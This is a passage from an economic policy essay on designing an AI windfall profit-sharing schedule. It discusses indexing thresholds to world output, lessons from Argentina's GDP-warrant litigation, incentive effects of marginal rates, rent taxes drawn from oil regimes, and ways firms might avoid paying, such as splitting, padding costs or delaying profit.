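Public finances can deteriorate even when no firm earns a windfall and nobody is unemployed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the 27 European Union countries. In the model, private firms compete perfectly, so they earn no excess profit, and everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work. The share of tasks that are automated rises by 5 percentage points in private business and 2.5 points in public services. Automating a task initially cuts its cost by 20%.

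In this model, output grows by 12%, yet government deficits widen by nearly 1% of value added at unchanged tax rates. Most of the increase comes from income moving from labour to capital, which European governments tax more lightly. The result assumes that public services grow with demand. If governments hold services at their current level, deficits shrink by 1.5% of value added, but that saving disappears if foreigners own the new capital, because their income largely escapes domestic tax. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity, but in the model growth raises tax revenue without easing the pressure on budgets.

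Competition also reduces how much a profit-sharing schedule can raise. Suppose AI cuts the cost of $10 trillion worth of services by 20%, saving $2 trillion a year. If one firm keeps the whole saving as profit, it owes $156 billion under the 2020 brackets. If four equal firms keep half of it between them and pass on the rest, they owe about $5 billion in total. If competition forces prices down by the full amount, nobody owes anything, although the public is $2 trillion better off. Revenue also falls with competition in Nayebi's model, and most of the fall happens as a monopoly gives way to a few competing firms.

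It is hard to predict how long large profits would last. Under the theoretical model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), owners of computing power keep earning rent only while capacity remains scarce. If new data centres catch up with demand, the profit shrinks and buyers benefit.

Lower prices reduce the amount a schedule must raise. If living costs fell by 10%, a $12,000 basic income could fall to $10,800 without leaving anyone worse off, which would save about $320 billion a year in the United States. But cheaper goods help people in proportion to what they spend. The same price cut saves $6,000 a year for a household that spends $60,000, $1,200 for a person living on $12,000, and nothing for someone who has lost all income.

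A schedule based on profit can't collect any of the gain that reaches people as lower prices, but a consumption tax can, because it applies to whatever people buy, no matter who made the profit. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current US taxes. Funding a basic income as well would need a higher rate.

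## How can a schedule keep pace with economic growth?

Decades may pass before a firm that signs a schedule owes anything large. By then the economy may have grown so much that a profit that looks extraordinary today is ordinary. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore made scale-sensitivity one of their six criteria. They were thinking especially of a future in which AI makes the economy grow much faster than usual, when the choice of index matters most.

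### Four ways to fix a threshold

The simplest threshold is a constant sum, like the $1 trillion in Bostrom's ceiling. Inflation and growth both erode it. The 3.8% US tax on investment income has kept the same $200,000 income threshold for single people since it took effect in 2013, so it reaches more people as prices and incomes rise.

A threshold can rise with inflation, as the main US income tax brackets do. It then keeps its purchasing power but still shrinks relative to a growing economy. The 2020 schedule avoids this by defining each threshold as a share of gross world product.

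A threshold can also be a multiple of the firm's own past value. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and Anthropic's fund adds its 2% steps as the company's value rises above a baseline. Some oil contracts similarly raise the government's share as a company's total revenue passes successive multiples of its total costs.

Suppose a firm earns $640 billion this year, or 0.5% of GWP. Its profit and stock market value then grow exactly as fast as the world economy, and prices rise by 2% a year. The threshold today is a profit of $1.28 trillion or, under the fourth rule, twice the firm's current stock market value. The table shows how long the firm takes to cross the threshold under each of the four rules.

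| Threshold | World economy grows 3% a year | World economy grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant sum | 14 years | 2.5 years |
| Sum indexed to inflation | 23 years | 2.6 years |
| 1% of world output | Never | Never |
| Twice the firm's value at signing | 14 years | 2.5 years |

At 3% growth, indexing the threshold to inflation delays the point at which the firm reaches it by about nine years. At 30% growth, indexing makes almost no difference, because inflation is then a small part of the growth that takes the firm past the threshold. After ten years of 30% growth, a threshold fixed at $1.28 trillion would be only 0.06% of GWP, while 1% of GWP would be $21.5 trillion. In today's economy, 0.06% of GWP is a profit of about $76 billion, and Apple earned that share in 2018 without any breakthrough in AI.

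A threshold set at a multiple of a firm's past value is in effect a constant sum that differs from one firm to another. If the multiple is two, a start-up worth $1 billion would cross the threshold at $2 billion, while a company worth $5 trillion would not cross it until $10 trillion. The rule needs no estimate of world output, and it suits a schedule meant to limit investors' returns. It is a poor measure of windfall, because a small firm can double in value many times and remain small.

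### When the world economy doubles

Setting the thresholds as a share of output protects a firm from paying windfall rates on an ordinary profit, but it also lowers the firm's payment when the rest of the economy grows. In the 2020 example, a firm earns $5 trillion when GWP is $268 trillion. The table holds that profit fixed and varies GWP.

| GWP | Profit as a share of GWP | Amount owed | Average rate |
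|---|---|---|---|
| $134 trillion | 3.7% | $744 billion | 14.9% |
| $268 trillion | 1.9% | $488 billion | 9.8% |
| $402 trillion | 1.2% | $232 billion | 4.6% |
| $536 trillion | 0.9% | $45 billion | 0.9% |

When GWP doubles, the amount owed falls by 91%. For a firm in the 20% bracket, the 2020 formula simplifies to

D = 0.20P − 0.00191W

where P is profit and W is GWP. Every extra $1 trillion of world output therefore cuts the bill by $1.91 billion until profit drops to 1% of GWP. To go on owing $488 billion after GWP doubled, the firm would have to raise its profit to about $7.6 trillion.

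The estimated cost of signing assumes the payment stays at $488 billion forever, but O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the real amount would depend on how GWP rises relative to profit. If profit stayed at $5 trillion while the economy grew by 3% a year, the payment would fall to $45 billion after about 21 years. At 30% growth, this would take about two and a half years.

Scale-sensitivity is meant to reduce payments somewhat. A firm whose profit is 0.9% of GWP has less economic weight than one at 1.9%, and the world needs its money less. In the example, the public receives $443 billion a year less from the firm, but world output is $268 trillion higher. Governments could replace the loss six times over by collecting 1% of the additional output.

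That argument assumes that governments can tax the additional output. If most of it belongs to other AI companies in a few countries, a poor country with no AI industry has nothing new to tax, and the Windfall Clause was meant to help in that situation. Growth doesn't lower the cost of the schedule's aims either. Paying everyone in the world $1 a day costs the same however large GWP becomes, and a basic income defined as a share of average income costs more as incomes rise. The firm's obligation could therefore collapse because AI had transformed the economy, which is the event the schedule was written for.

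A fall in the payment is easier to defend than a fall this large. When GWP doubles, the firm's share of GWP halves but its payment falls by 91%, because the marginal rate drops from 20% to 1% at the threshold. If the average rate were proportional to the firm's share of GWP, starting from the same $488 billion, the payment would halve to $244 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues mention a smoothly rising marginal rate as a possible variation, though they worry that people would find it harder to follow.

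A floor would also help. Suppose a firm always owed at least 5% of its profit above $1 trillion, with the $1 trillion threshold indexed to inflation. The firm in the example would still owe $488 billion at the original GWP, but $200 billion if GWP doubled. After years of very fast growth, the floor would begin to apply to ordinary companies, so it should be low and the parties should revisit it.

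### What counts as world output

A threshold set as a share of GWP requires an estimate of GWP, and estimates differ in growth rate as well as level. According to the broker JM Financial Services, the IMF forecast 2026 growth of 3.1% on its headline measure, which weights countries by purchasing power, but 2.6% at market exchange rates. If both rates continued for 30 years, a threshold that followed the headline measure would end up 16% higher than one that followed the market-rate measure.

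Market exchange rates also add noise. If the dollar rose by 10% against every other currency, and three-quarters of world output came from outside the United States, GWP in dollars would fall by almost 7%. In the 2020 example, the firm's bill would rise by about $35 billion, even though output had not fallen and the firm had earned no more.

Growth is harder to measure when AI makes goods very cheap. Suppose people spend $10 trillion a year on certain services, and AI cuts the price by 90%. If they then buy three times as much, they spend $3 trillion. Statisticians would record $30 trillion of output at the old prices but only $3 trillion at the new ones. They may not count anything that AI provides for free.

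The 2020 schedule compares profit with GWP in the same year, so both can be measured in that year's prices. This is sensible because falling prices change both what a dollar of profit buys and what a dollar of output represents. But GWP could stay flat in dollars while people's lives improved greatly, and the firm's obligation would not fall to reflect the improvement.

A very large firm's own output is part of the GWP that its profit is compared with. If the firm earns another dollar by producing something new, GWP also rises by a dollar, which lowers the effective marginal rate to 19.8% in the 20% bracket and 46.8% in the 50% bracket. A contract could remove this effect by comparing profit with everyone else's output. In the 2020 example, leaving the $5 trillion profit out of GWP would raise the bill from $488 billion to about $498 billion. The correction is small for any plausible firm,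 and it would give the parties one more number to argue about.

### Argentina's dispute over a revised GDP series

Argentina has already fought a long legal battle over a contract that pays out when an economy does better than expected. *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024), a judgment of the Court of Appeal in London, describes the contract's origin. After defaulting on its debts, Argentina asked creditors to swap about $94 billion of old debt for new bonds worth much less. Some creditors thought the government's growth forecasts were too pessimistic. To encourage creditors to accept the swap, Argentina gave those who did an additional security linked to its gross domestic product (GDP), issued in 2005 and again in 2010.

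The security contained a table of expected GDP for every year from 2005 to 2034. It paid holders a share of 5% of the excess over the table, on three conditions:

- GDP had to be above the table's figure for that year.
- GDP had to have grown faster that year than the table did.
- Total payments over the life of the security could not exceed 48% of its face value.

The table was in 1993 prices. Statistical offices need to update the base year periodically, because an old one gives the wrong weight to industries that have changed and misses products that did not exist then. International guidance is to do this every five to ten years, so everyone could expect several updates before the security expired. The contract included a formula for adjusting the table.

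In March 2014, Argentina's statistics office began measuring GDP in 2004 prices. Changes in what it counted and how raised measured GDP by about 27%, excluding the effect of inflation. They also altered growth rates unevenly. Growth in 2008, for instance, was 6.76% in the old series and 3.10% in the new one.

Everything then depended on growth in 2013, which was 2.93% in the new series. Argentina adjusted the whole table once, using the ratio between the new and old series for 2012. Multiplying every figure by the same number left the table's growth rates as they were, so the economy had to beat 3.22%, and Argentina announced that it owed nothing. The holders argued that the formula required a fresh adjustment every year, using that year's own ratio. The growth rate to beat then becomes

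(1 + table growth) × (1 + new-series growth) / (1 + old-series growth) − 1

Guillermo Nielsen, who had led Argentina's debt restructuring, put the result at about 1.38%. That implies growth of roughly 4.8% in the old series. Under the holders' reading, the economy passes the test in the new series only if it would have passed in the old one.

The High Court sided with the holders in 2023 and ordered a payment of about €1.3 billion. The Court of Appeal agreed that the wording was clear. Argentina objected that the holders' reading would require it to keep calculating GDP in 1993 prices until the security expired, which the experts agreed no statistical office had ever done. The judges answered that the work would not be unduly difficult or expensive, and that the contract implied a duty to publish whatever figures its terms required. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*Argentina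 rejected by UK Supreme Court in US$1.5-billion bond case*, Buenos Aires Times, 2024).

The final judgment did not settle the argument about data. In March 2026 the holders' lawyers put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion and announced a new claim of €1.58 billion for 2017, 2021 and 2022 (Quinn Emanuel, *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants*, 2026). Argentina had by then published figures in 1993 prices for 2014 to 2024, but the holders say it did not follow the old method closely enough. Its new series starts in 2013 at a level 12.5% below the one the court had found. By June the holders had collected about €300 million from a guarantee, and the two sides expected to hold talks (Maza, *Tras cerrar el capítulo holdouts, el Gobierno queda frente a frente*, 2026).

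A parallel case in New York has gone better for Argentina, mostly on procedural grounds. In September 2025 a judge dismissed the claims of nine hedge funds because they had not met the contract's conditions for suing individually, according to *S&C Obtains Dismissal of Claims for Argentina in Litigation Over GDP-Linked Securities* (2025), by Argentina's lawyers, Sullivan & Cromwell. The trustee, which acts for all holders, could continue with claims for some years but had waited too long to claim for 2014 to 2016.

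A windfall schedule would avoid part of this trouble. It compares profit and output within a single year, so it needs no table of expected growth and no constant prices. A change in what statisticians count would still affect how much the firm owes. If a new method raised GWP by 27% in the 2020 example, the firm's bill would fall by $138 billion a year. The Court of Appeal observed that "'true' GDP does not exist as a real world concept", so a contract cannot just refer to the correct figure.

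### Writing the index into the contract

The parties should name a single published series and say which edition applies. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that naming an unbiased expert body, such as the World Bank, would make disputes less likely. The contract should also name a fallback, such as the IMF, and an independent expert in case both stop publishing a suitable figure. A firm bound by such a contract would have less control over the statistics than Argentina, whose own statistics office decided when to change the base year.

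Estimates of gross world product (GWP) take time to publish, and the first ones are provisional. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) uses data available up to 1 April, so a firm whose financial year ends in December would wait until spring for an estimate of that year's output. In the 2020 example, a 1% revision to GWP changes the bill by about $5 billion. The firm could pay based on the first estimate and settle the difference once, two years later, ignoring any revisions after that.

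Before Argentina issued its securities, a 2004 paper by Eduardo Borensztein and Paolo Mauro proposed a similar cut-off for GDP-linked bonds, under which revisions after a set date would be ignored. Borensztein later gave expert evidence for Argentina, and the Court of Appeal cited the paper. US tax law uses such a cut-off for income tax brackets. It specifies a price index, averages it over the twelve months to August and uses the figures available on a particular date, so later revisions don't change past tax bills.

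A schedule needs to treat a change in the World Bank's methods separately from an ordinary revision, because it can change GWP by far more. The White House Council of Economic Advisers suggested in 2004 that governments could keep calculating the old series until their GDP-linked contracts expired. A firm and a public fund cannot make the World Bank do that, but they could adjust the thresholds once, using a year for which both series exist. If the new method raised GWP by 27%, the 1% threshold would become about 0.79%, and the firm would owe the same amount as before. Argentina wanted a similar adjustment, and the holders objected that the result depended on the year of the change, which Argentina could choose. The signatories to a profit-sharing schedule would not have that choice, because the World Bank decides when to change its methods.

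Averaging over several years reduces the effect of currency swings and bad estimates. The US minimum tax on large corporations, for example, applies to companies whose profit averages more than $1 billion over three years. A windfall schedule must average profit and GWP over the same years. Suppose both grow by 30% a year, and a firm earns $1.54 trillion when GWP is $128 trillion. Based on that year's figures, the firm owes about $63 billion. If the contract averaged both over three years, the firm would owe about $49 billion. If the contract averaged only profit, the firm would seem to earn less than 1% of GWP and would owe about $11 billion.

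A contract could also cap the automatic adjustment, for example by letting thresholds rise with GWP by no more than 5% a year after inflation. At 3% growth, the cap would never apply. At 30% growth, the firm that stays at 0.5% of GWP would cross the windfall threshold after about three years, whereas without the cap it would never cross it. The capped schedule would therefore collect money during an economic explosion, when the ordinary index would collect little. After ten years of 30% growth, though, the threshold would fall to about 0.12% of GWP, a share that NVIDIA already earns. The cap therefore works only as a temporary measure until the parties can review the thresholds.

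The timing of reviews should depend on growth as well as the calendar. A review every five years is reasonable at 3% growth, but at 30% the economy would be 3.7 times as large by the next review. If the parties met whenever real gross world product had grown by 25% since the last review, they would meet about every seven and a half years at 3% growth and about every ten months at 30%. The contract would also need to keep the existing rules in force until the parties agreed on new ones. Otherwise a firm expecting a large bill could avoid it by refusing to agree.

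## Does the schedule leave a firm with a reason to earn more?

Once the thresholds keep pace with the economy, the rates above them determine how hard a firm will try to cross them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask that a signatory always be better off earning more profit. Whether a schedule meets this condition depends on the marginal rate and hardly at all on the average rate.

Suppose firms A and B each make $100 billion in profit. Firm A owes $40 billion whatever it earns. Firm B owes 90% of profit above $95 billion, which comes to $4.5 billion. Each could launch a product that would add $10 billion to its profit. Firm A would keep all $10 billion and firm B only $1 billion, so firm A has more reason to launch, even though it owes almost nine times as much before the launch. The average rate, meaning the share of total profit a firm owes, matters for larger choices, such as whether to start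 an AI company at all.

A flat tax on profit leaves a firm with the same reason to earn more. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models such a tax on firms that replace workers with AI. A firm that pays a share t of its profit π keeps (1 − t)π, and the plan that produces the highest π also produces the highest (1 − t)π. The firm therefore automates exactly as much as it would without the tax. That defeats the aim in the model, which is to slow layoffs, but it is what the designer of a profit-sharing schedule wants. A schedule can change the firm's decisions if the rate varies with the size of the profit, or if the firm bears costs that its accounts leave out, such as the return its shareholders could have earned elsewhere.

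### Cliffs, brackets and ceilings

A cliff is a point where the total owed jumps. For example, a schedule might take 1% of profit between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, but 20% of a firm's whole profit once that profit reaches 1% of GWP. With GWP at $128 trillion, a firm just short of $1.28 trillion in profit owes about $11.5 billion and keeps $1.268 trillion. One more dollar of profit raises the bill to $256 billion and leaves the firm with $1.024 trillion. The firm would then keep less at any profit between $1.28 trillion and about $1.586 trillion than it would by stopping just below the threshold.

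Under the 2020 brackets, the same firm keeps 80 cents of each dollar above the threshold, before tax, so it never loses by crossing it. The firm still has a weaker incentive to shift profit, because moving a dollar from just above the threshold to just below it saves 19 cents. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge the jump in the marginal rate, but argue that the more smoothly the total owed rises, the harder it is for a firm to decide when to start evading.

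A 100% rate above a ceiling, as in Bostrom's early version, removes the reason to earn more. Past the ceiling, shareholders would gain nothing from a $10 billion project that brought in $30 billion, and would lose nothing if the firm wasted $20 billion. The 2020 report mentions a variation that caps the dividends on each share, modelled on OpenAI's old limit on investors' returns. Shareholders who had reached the cap would face a 100% rate while the others would still benefit from growth, so the firm's behaviour would depend on which group controlled it.

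Corporate tax can remove a firm's reason to earn more even when the schedule's own rate is below 100%. If a schedule took 80% of the next dollar and the firm also paid 21% tax on that full dollar, it would owe $1.01 and lose a cent by earning it.

### What a firm keeps of its next dollar

The share of an extra dollar of profit that a firm keeps depends on whether it can deduct its profit-sharing payment from taxable income. If c is the schedule's marginal rate and t is the tax rate, the firm keeps (1 − t)(1 − c) with a full deduction and 1 − t − c with none.

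US law lies between the two. Since the start of 2026, a company can deduct only the part of its charitable gifts between 1% and 10% of taxable income, so the largest possible deduction is 9% of that income. Once a firm's payment exceeds the 10% limit, each further dollar of profit adds 9 cents to the deduction, and the firm keeps 1 − c − 0.91t of that dollar. The table uses the 21% federal rate and leaves out state and foreign taxes.

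| Treatment of the payment | Kept in the 20% bracket | Kept in the 50% bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Fully deductible | 63.2 cents | 39.5 cents |
| US rules, payment above the 10% limit | 60.9 cents | 30.9 cents |
| Not deductible | 59.0 cents | 29.0 cents |

For a firm with a windfall, the US rules thus allow almost no deduction. An American shareholder in the top bracket would also pay 23.8% tax on dividends, leaving 23.5 of the 30.9 cents.

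Even without a tax deduction, a contract can let the firm keep as much as in the first row by applying the brackets to profit after tax. Of each dollar of pre-tax profit in the 50% bracket, the government would take 21 cents, and the firm and the fund would get 39.5 cents each. With a full deduction, the firm would still keep 39.5 cents, but the fund would receive 50 cents and the government 10.5.

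The 50% rate in the 2020 schedule may never apply to any firm, so the right-hand column matters more for a schedule that starts that rate at 1% of GWP to raise more money.

### The case that the Clause deters investment

A critic who posts as Larks and had worked as an equity analyst for five years raised the problem in a published exchange with Cullen O'Keefe. Larks imagined a moderately risky project with a 20% pre-tax return. Corporate tax of about 25% and a Clause payment of about 50%, without a deduction, would cut the return to 5%. Few firms would invest for that, and society would lose what the project would have produced.

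The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the bracket. At current US rates, the same project returns 12.2% in the 20% bracket, which a firm that needs 10% would accept, and 6.2% in the 50% bracket, which it would reject. To reach 10%, a project must return 12.7% before tax with no schedule, 16.4% in the 20% bracket and 32.4% in the 50% bracket.

Larks's example also assumes that the firm cannot immediately deduct the project's cost from its profit. If it can, then ignoring tax, spending $100 on research reduces its profit by $100 and its payment by $50. If the project then earns $20 a year, the firm keeps $10, which is still a 20% return on its net cost of $50. Accounting rules generally treat research as an immediate cost, so the objection need not apply to research, but it does apply to data centres because firms write off their cost over several years.

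The offset works only if the firm is in the same bracket when it spends as when it earns. An AI developer with losses saves nothing on its payment while it builds the technology, then owes 20% or 50% once the technology succeeds. Since a windfall is a large jump in profit, many signatories would be in that position, and for them Larks's figure is about right.

The 2020 report had already addressed the concern that sharing profits would weaken a firm's incentives. It argues that windfall profits are so unlikely that they make up little of a firm's present value, so a promise to share them should barely change what the firm does now. It also argues that a top rate of 50% leaves room to invest, and that firms will sign only if signing is largely in their interest. Finally, it holds that the public deserves some return, even if that slows innovation, because it paid for much of the basic research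 and education behind AI.

Larks replied that a firm's voluntary signature shows little about how the Clause will affect its incentives. A firm may sign while the promise costs it little, only for the Clause to badly reduce its incentives later, and a chief executive may sign for the praise. Larks also objected to the claim that the Clause makes firms pay for harm they do to others. High profit is not itself a harm, Larks argued, and a charge meant to correct a harm should apply to the harm, as a carbon tax does.

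O'Keefe conceded that the Clause would discourage innovation to some extent, and that the report's arguments were reasons why this might not be so bad. O'Keefe still thought its benefits would probably outweigh the loss. On harms, O'Keefe compared the Clause to a petrol tax that pays for roads. Fuel use is an imperfect measure of road wear, but the two are correlated. O'Keefe agreed that a charge on the harms themselves would be better.

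The two sides were partly talking about different stages of the agreement. When a firm signs, a remote chance of a 50% rate has little effect on its plans, as the report says. Once the firm reaches that bracket, every new project bears the full rate, as Larks says. The low cost of signing is therefore no evidence that the schedule will do little damage later.

### Does economic theory rule out taxing capital?

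Larks based the wider case on the Chamley–Judd result, which the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd reached separately in the mid-1980s. In their models people live forever and save, and the best long-run tax on capital is zero, even for a government that wants to help workers at the expense of capitalists. One common explanation is that the tax compounds. A tax that cuts the return on savings from 5% to 4% leaves a saver with about 1% less after one year and about 38% less after 50 years. People then save less, firms have less capital, and wages fall. O'Keefe admitted to writing the report without knowing this literature.

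Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that the original models do not generally imply a zero long-run tax on capital. Much depends on how readily people postpone spending when saving pays better, measured by the intertemporal elasticity of substitution. In Judd's model, when this elasticity is below one, the best tax on capital rises over time and stays high. People who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future spending, and the extra capital raises wages for a long while. When the elasticity is above one, the best tax does fall to zero, but a tax on wealth may take centuries to drop below 1%.

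Chamley's model limits the tax rate so that the government cannot confiscate wealth. Straub and Werning prove that if the elasticity is below one and government debt is high enough, the best policy keeps the tax at that limit forever. The zero result still holds under some assumptions, such as when the limit applies only at the start and people have standard preferences. Sanchirico's *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High* (2020) traces both the zero and the very high rate in Judd's model to an oddity in how mathematics treats infinity, which matters little for actual tax policy.

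Larks's 5% example doesn't depend on the theorem, so it still holds. Judd's model, as Straub and Werning set it out, also assumes perfect competition, in which no firm earns more than the market return on its capital. It therefore doesn't cover the profit of a firm with no serious rival, and a windfall may be that kind of profit. O'Keefe pointed to newer work in favour of taxing capital, but admitted that the Clause does not necessarily single out such profit.

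### Charging only economic rent

A charge that falls only on economic rent, the profit above the return investors need, should not deter any worthwhile project. AI profits can include such rent. *Korinek & Stiglitz — AI, Innovator Rents and Non-Distortionary Redistribution*, a summary of work by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, explains that innovators earn more than innovating costs them when scarce talent, patents or a head start keep rivals out.

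*Taxing Windfall Profits in the Energy Sector* (Baunsgaard and Vernon, 2022), an IMF note, describes how governments calculate such a charge on oil projects. The firm keeps a running balance of money spent and received. While the balance is negative, the shortfall grows each year by a set rate of return. The firm owes nothing until the balance turns positive, then owes a share of whatever comes in.

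Suppose a firm invests $100 billion and then receives $60 billion a year for three years. The set return is 10% and the public's share is 50%.

| Year | Cash flow | Balance brought forward, plus 10% | New balance | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0 | −100 | 0 |
| 1 | +60 | −110 | −50 | 0 |
| 2 | +60 | −55 | +5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | +60 | 0 | +60 | 30 |

The firm owes $32.5 billion in all. Discounted at 10%, those payments equal exactly half of what the project is worth to the firm beyond its required return.

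A weaker project that also costs $100 billion and brings in $40.2 billion a year earns exactly 10%. Its balance reaches zero in the last year, so the firm owes nothing and goes ahead. If the firm instead paid 50% of its ordinary profit and wrote off the cost evenly over three years, it would owe $3.4 billion a year, its return would fall to about 5%, and it would not invest.

The rent charge raises less from the good project, $32.5 billion rather than $40 billion, and someone has to choose the set return, which Baunsgaard and Vernon call "contentious". If it is 10% and investors need 15%, the charge deters them again. For oil, they recommend testing whether the set return is at least the return that investors require.

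Risk makes the choice much harder for AI. Suppose a lab can spend $100 billion on a project with a one in four chance of returning $500 billion a year later, and otherwise nothing. On average it gets back $125 billion, a 25% return. Under the 50% rent charge, a successful lab subtracts $110 billion, owes half of the other $390 billion and keeps $305 billion. Because the charge treats the reward for taking a risk as rent, the lab gets back only $76 billion on average and would not invest.

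To fix this, the fund could pay the lab half of its loss when it fails, which would mean sending $55 billion to a company that had just wasted $100 billion. Alternatively, a successful lab could deduct the cost of four attempts, since on average one in four succeeds. It would then owe $30 billion, and its average outcome would be $117.5 billion. The parties would have to agree on the deduction beforehand, because nobody can tell after a success whether the odds had been one in four or one in two.

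A schedule can also combine an allowance for capital with the 2020 brackets. If the firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060 had $10 trillion of capital, and a 10% return on that capital were exempt, the brackets would apply to $4 trillion and the firm would owe $288 billion instead of $488 billion. A firm that earned $3 trillion on $30 trillion of capital would owe nothing instead of $88 billion. Keeping the brackets also spares a small company that earns a huge return on a tiny investment, because its profit includes rent but is too small to be a windfall.

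Early revenue would be lower. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), rents are too small at the start of automation for a profit tax to work alone, so a government would also have to tax the workers whose skills AI complements.

### Evidence from oil

The best support for the claim that a government can take a high share of profit without deterring investment comes from Baunsgaard and Vernon, who applied several countries' tax rules to the same hypothetical oil project. Norway would take about 85% of the profit, while the United States would take about 40% if the project were offshore. Yet the project becomes worth starting at an oil price only $5 a barrel higher in Norway, because Norway's extra tax allows for the cost of investment and takes little from weak projects.

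This result comes from a model of one project, though, and oil differs from AI in where the rent arises. An oil company earns most of its rent from a deposit that cannot move. Baunsgaard and Vernon say that rent from patents or know-how tends to be smaller in that industry. For an AI developer, it may be nearly all of the rent, and the developer can take it elsewhere.

Many oil contracts in developing countries use a simpler rule based on the R-factor, the company's total net revenue so far divided by its total investment. The company has recovered its investment when the ratio reaches 1, and the government's share of the profit rises as the ratio passes higher steps. The rule ignores the time value of money, so a company that doubles its money in three years reaches the same step as one that takes twenty.

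An R-factor schedule can also contain a cliff. Suppose the government's share rises from 40% to 60% of the whole year's profit once the ratio reaches 2. A company that has received $20.2 billion and invested $10 billion has a ratio of 2.02, so it keeps 40% of this year's $3 billion profit, or $1.2 billion. If it spends $200 million on equipment it doesn't need, and the contract lets it recover that cost first, its ratio falls to 1.98 and it keeps 60% of $2.8 billion, or $1.68 billion, which is $480 million more. Applying the higher share only to profit above the step would remove most of this gain.

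An allowance that is too generous causes waste as well. The United Kingdom introduced a temporary 25% levy on oil and gas profits in 2022, which brought the combined rate to 65%. To protect investment, it let companies deduct £180 from the levy's base for every £100 they invested, and an older charge had a similar bonus. If a company could use all its deductions at once, £100 of investment saved £91.25 in tax. The company then kept 35p of each pound it earned, so it could break even on a project that brought in only £25 for every £100 spent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues more generally that exemptions and credits let a government target a tax more precisely but can invite gaming.

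Baunsgaard and Vernon advise governments to introduce a permanent charge on economic rent before companies invest. A temporary windfall tax makes investors expect further temporary taxes and raises no more money than a permanent tax would. The same reasoning favours agreeing on an AI schedule early. They also advise against taxing revenue, because the tax applies even to firms with no profit and can push up prices.

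*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates a United Kingdom in which companies pay for AI through licence fees and deduct those fees from their profit. Corporate tax then collects almost nothing, and only a levy on revenue or on the fees themselves reaches the rent. This happens because one country can tax only part of the supply chain. A schedule based on the AI owner's worldwide profit would count the licence fees and could still deduct costs.

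### Splitting the firm

Any schedule whose rate rises with a firm's size rewards the firm for becoming smaller. Under the 2020 brackets, one firm with $5 trillion of profit in the 2060 example owes $488 billion. Two firms with $2.5 trillion each would both fall below the 20% bracket and owe $22.3 billion apiece, or about $45 billion together, and nineteen equal firms would owe nothing. Splitting in two saves the shareholders $443 billion a year, so they gain unless the split reduces total profit by about 9% or more.

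A tax whose rates rise with profits, such as the one in Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, would create the same temptation.

Under the Clause proposed by O'Keefe and colleagues, the parent company would be bound and the profits of all its subsidiaries would be added up, wherever they earn them, so moving profit within the group would not change what it owes. It is harder to cover a firm that splits into two independent companies by giving its shareholders stock in both, because the two would no longer share a parent. The contract should therefore bind successors and apply the brackets to their combined profit. This rule could lapse after about ten years, when the companies have become real competitors with different owners.

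The schedule also discourages mergers. Two signatories with $2.5 trillion of profit each would owe $443 billion more a year if they merged. That might be an advantage if the schedule is meant to limit the concentration of wealth.

A firm might also try to avoid the schedule by selling the technology to a firm outside the contract, but O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the sale price counts as profit. With their brackets, the deterrent is stronger than they say. If the firm sold its business for $50 trillion, ten times its annual profit, the whole price would count as profit in a single year and the firm would owe $16.4 trillion. If it kept the business, it would owe $488 billion a year, worth about $4.9 trillion today at a 10% discount rate. Early sales remain a loophole, because the price is low while success is still uncertain. Larks noted that a firm might sell a risky, innovative division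 for a good price. To close the loophole, the contract would have to require any buyer of the AI business to sign too.

### Padding costs and delaying profit

A firm can also lower its payment under the schedule by padding, which means spending on things the business doesn't need, such as lavish offices or excessive pay, because the lower payment offsets part of the cost. Without a schedule, a wasted dollar costs shareholders 79 cents after federal tax. It costs them about 61 cents in the 20% bracket and about 31 cents in the 50% bracket. Managers who enjoy the spending will find it easier to justify as the cost to shareholders falls.

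O'Keefe and colleagues give unnecessary capital expenditure as their example of how a firm could lower its profit, but a firm writes off a building or a data centre gradually, so spending on pay and research lowers profit faster. The contract could exclude pay above a limit from the costs used to calculate profit. US tax law does something similar for public companies, which can't deduct more than $1 million a year in pay for each of their top executives.

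The schedule also needs a rule for prices between related companies. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, observe that owners can manipulate the price of AI services more easily than the rental price of capital. A signatory could sell its AI cheaply to a company with the same shareholders so that the profit appears there instead. The usual remedy is to calculate profit as if the signatory had charged what an unrelated customer would pay, though a unique AI system may have no comparable market price.

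A firm has a reason to delay profit when it expects to be in a lower bracket later. With GWP at $128 trillion, a firm that earns $1.5 trillion this year and expects $1 trillion next year would owe $64 billion over the two years. If it delayed $220 billion of profit until the second year, it would stay out of the 20% bracket in both years and owe $22 billion. Averaging profit over several years removes this gain, but it does little about a firm that reinvests nearly everything for a decade while its share price rises sharply. For that case, the 2020 report suggests basing the amount owed on market value, which managers can't push down without upsetting shareholders.

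Much of that reinvestment would go into research, which the public may want. A schedule could spread the deduction for research costs over several years, so that a sudden burst of spending reduces this year's profit by less. The United States required this of companies from 2022 and restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in 2025. But spreading the cost brings back the loss of return in Larks's example. The running balance used for oil projects avoids the conflict because unrecovered costs grow at the set rate of return. If that rate matches the firm's cost of capital and the public's share is the same every year, the firm neither loses by waiting for its deduction nor gains by delaying its profit.

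## Can a firm that signs still compete with one that does not?

AI developers compete for investors, staff and computing power, and a schedule that binds only some of them imposes a cost that the others avoid. The 2020 report accepts this as a valid concern. Investors who can choose between two equally promising firms will pay more for the one that has not signed. If the firms most willing to share their profits are also the most careful, the Clause could make it less likely that a careful firm wins.

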